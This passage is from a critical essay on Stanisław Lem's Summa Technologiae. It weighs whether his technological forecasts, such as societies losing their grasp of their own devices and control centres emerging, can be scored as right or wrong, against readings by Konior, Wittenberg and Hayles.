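Lists of topics make the problem worse, because a topic can't be wrong. The *New Scientist* list on Lem's website includes artificial intelligence and nanotechnology. To find out whether Lem was wrong about nanotechnology, a reader would have to check what he said in the book, which the list does not encourage anyone to do.

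### The case against keeping score

Several of Lem's best readers would consider this counting irrelevant. Konior (2023) calls him "a formidable technology theorist" whose book offers hypotheses about what technology is and how it shapes human knowledge and evolution. In *Existential Technologies*, Konior stresses that Lem describes broad tendencies and does not guess at particular tools. She quotes his joke about what a caveman would expect of the future: "Huge, magnificently hewn stones." On this view, someone who checks Lem's book against a list of current gadgets makes the caveman's mistake of thinking only in terms of familiar technology.

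This is a good objection to the lists, but a theory of technology also has consequences that can turn out wrong. One tendency Lem describes is that society as a whole gradually loses its understanding of its own devices (pages 96 and 97). That claim is broad enough to satisfy Konior, and people can still compare it with what happened.

Her reading also fits the pages on regulators less well than the rest of the book. In the 2023 piece she says Lem sets out to avoid an ethical perspective, yet in these pages he asks whether a steel mill may "devour" its competitors and insists that decisions stay in human hands. She does list cryptocracy among the ethical concerns he addresses, but she explains it as leaving too much responsibility to machines, whereas Lem meant government that hides what it is doing.

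Lem never settles how closely the evolution of technology resembles that of living things. David Wittenberg considers this indecision a strength of the book, perhaps even its philosophical essence. He adds that Lem's theory of language may prevent a fully adequate analysis, but that this weakness leaves room for unrestrained speculation.

The pages on regulators contain similar hesitations. Lem rejects machine rule on page 109 but expects control centres to "emerge and grow" on page 147. Anyone scoring the forecast has to choose one of these sentences, and for a reader like Wittenberg the choice would spoil what is most interesting. But if admirers value Lem for leaving a question open, they shouldn't also credit him afterwards with whichever answer proved correct.

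Hayles looks for value that a score can't measure. An idea that nobody has seriously tried, as may be true of Lem's "information farm", is neither a hit nor a miss. She also reads the book as a mirror image of *The Cyberiad*, Lem's comic robot fables, published a year later. In her view, he hoped that *Summa Technologiae* would make scientists take him seriously, and the strain made his prose ponderous, whereas the fables are full of puns and invented words. Ideas that he dismisses in the essays as ungrounded science fiction return in the fables as satire, so a scorer would mark them as rejected and miss this later use.

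These are good reasons to read the book, but its forecasts are still open to checking, because Lem assessed them himself. He judged the book a success in 1992, a year after pressing his claim about virtual reality against Kołakowski. Cyberneticists were used to such assessments. Wiener opened his 1960 article by recalling the many predictions in *Cybernetics* and saying that, thirteen years later, it was time to take stock.
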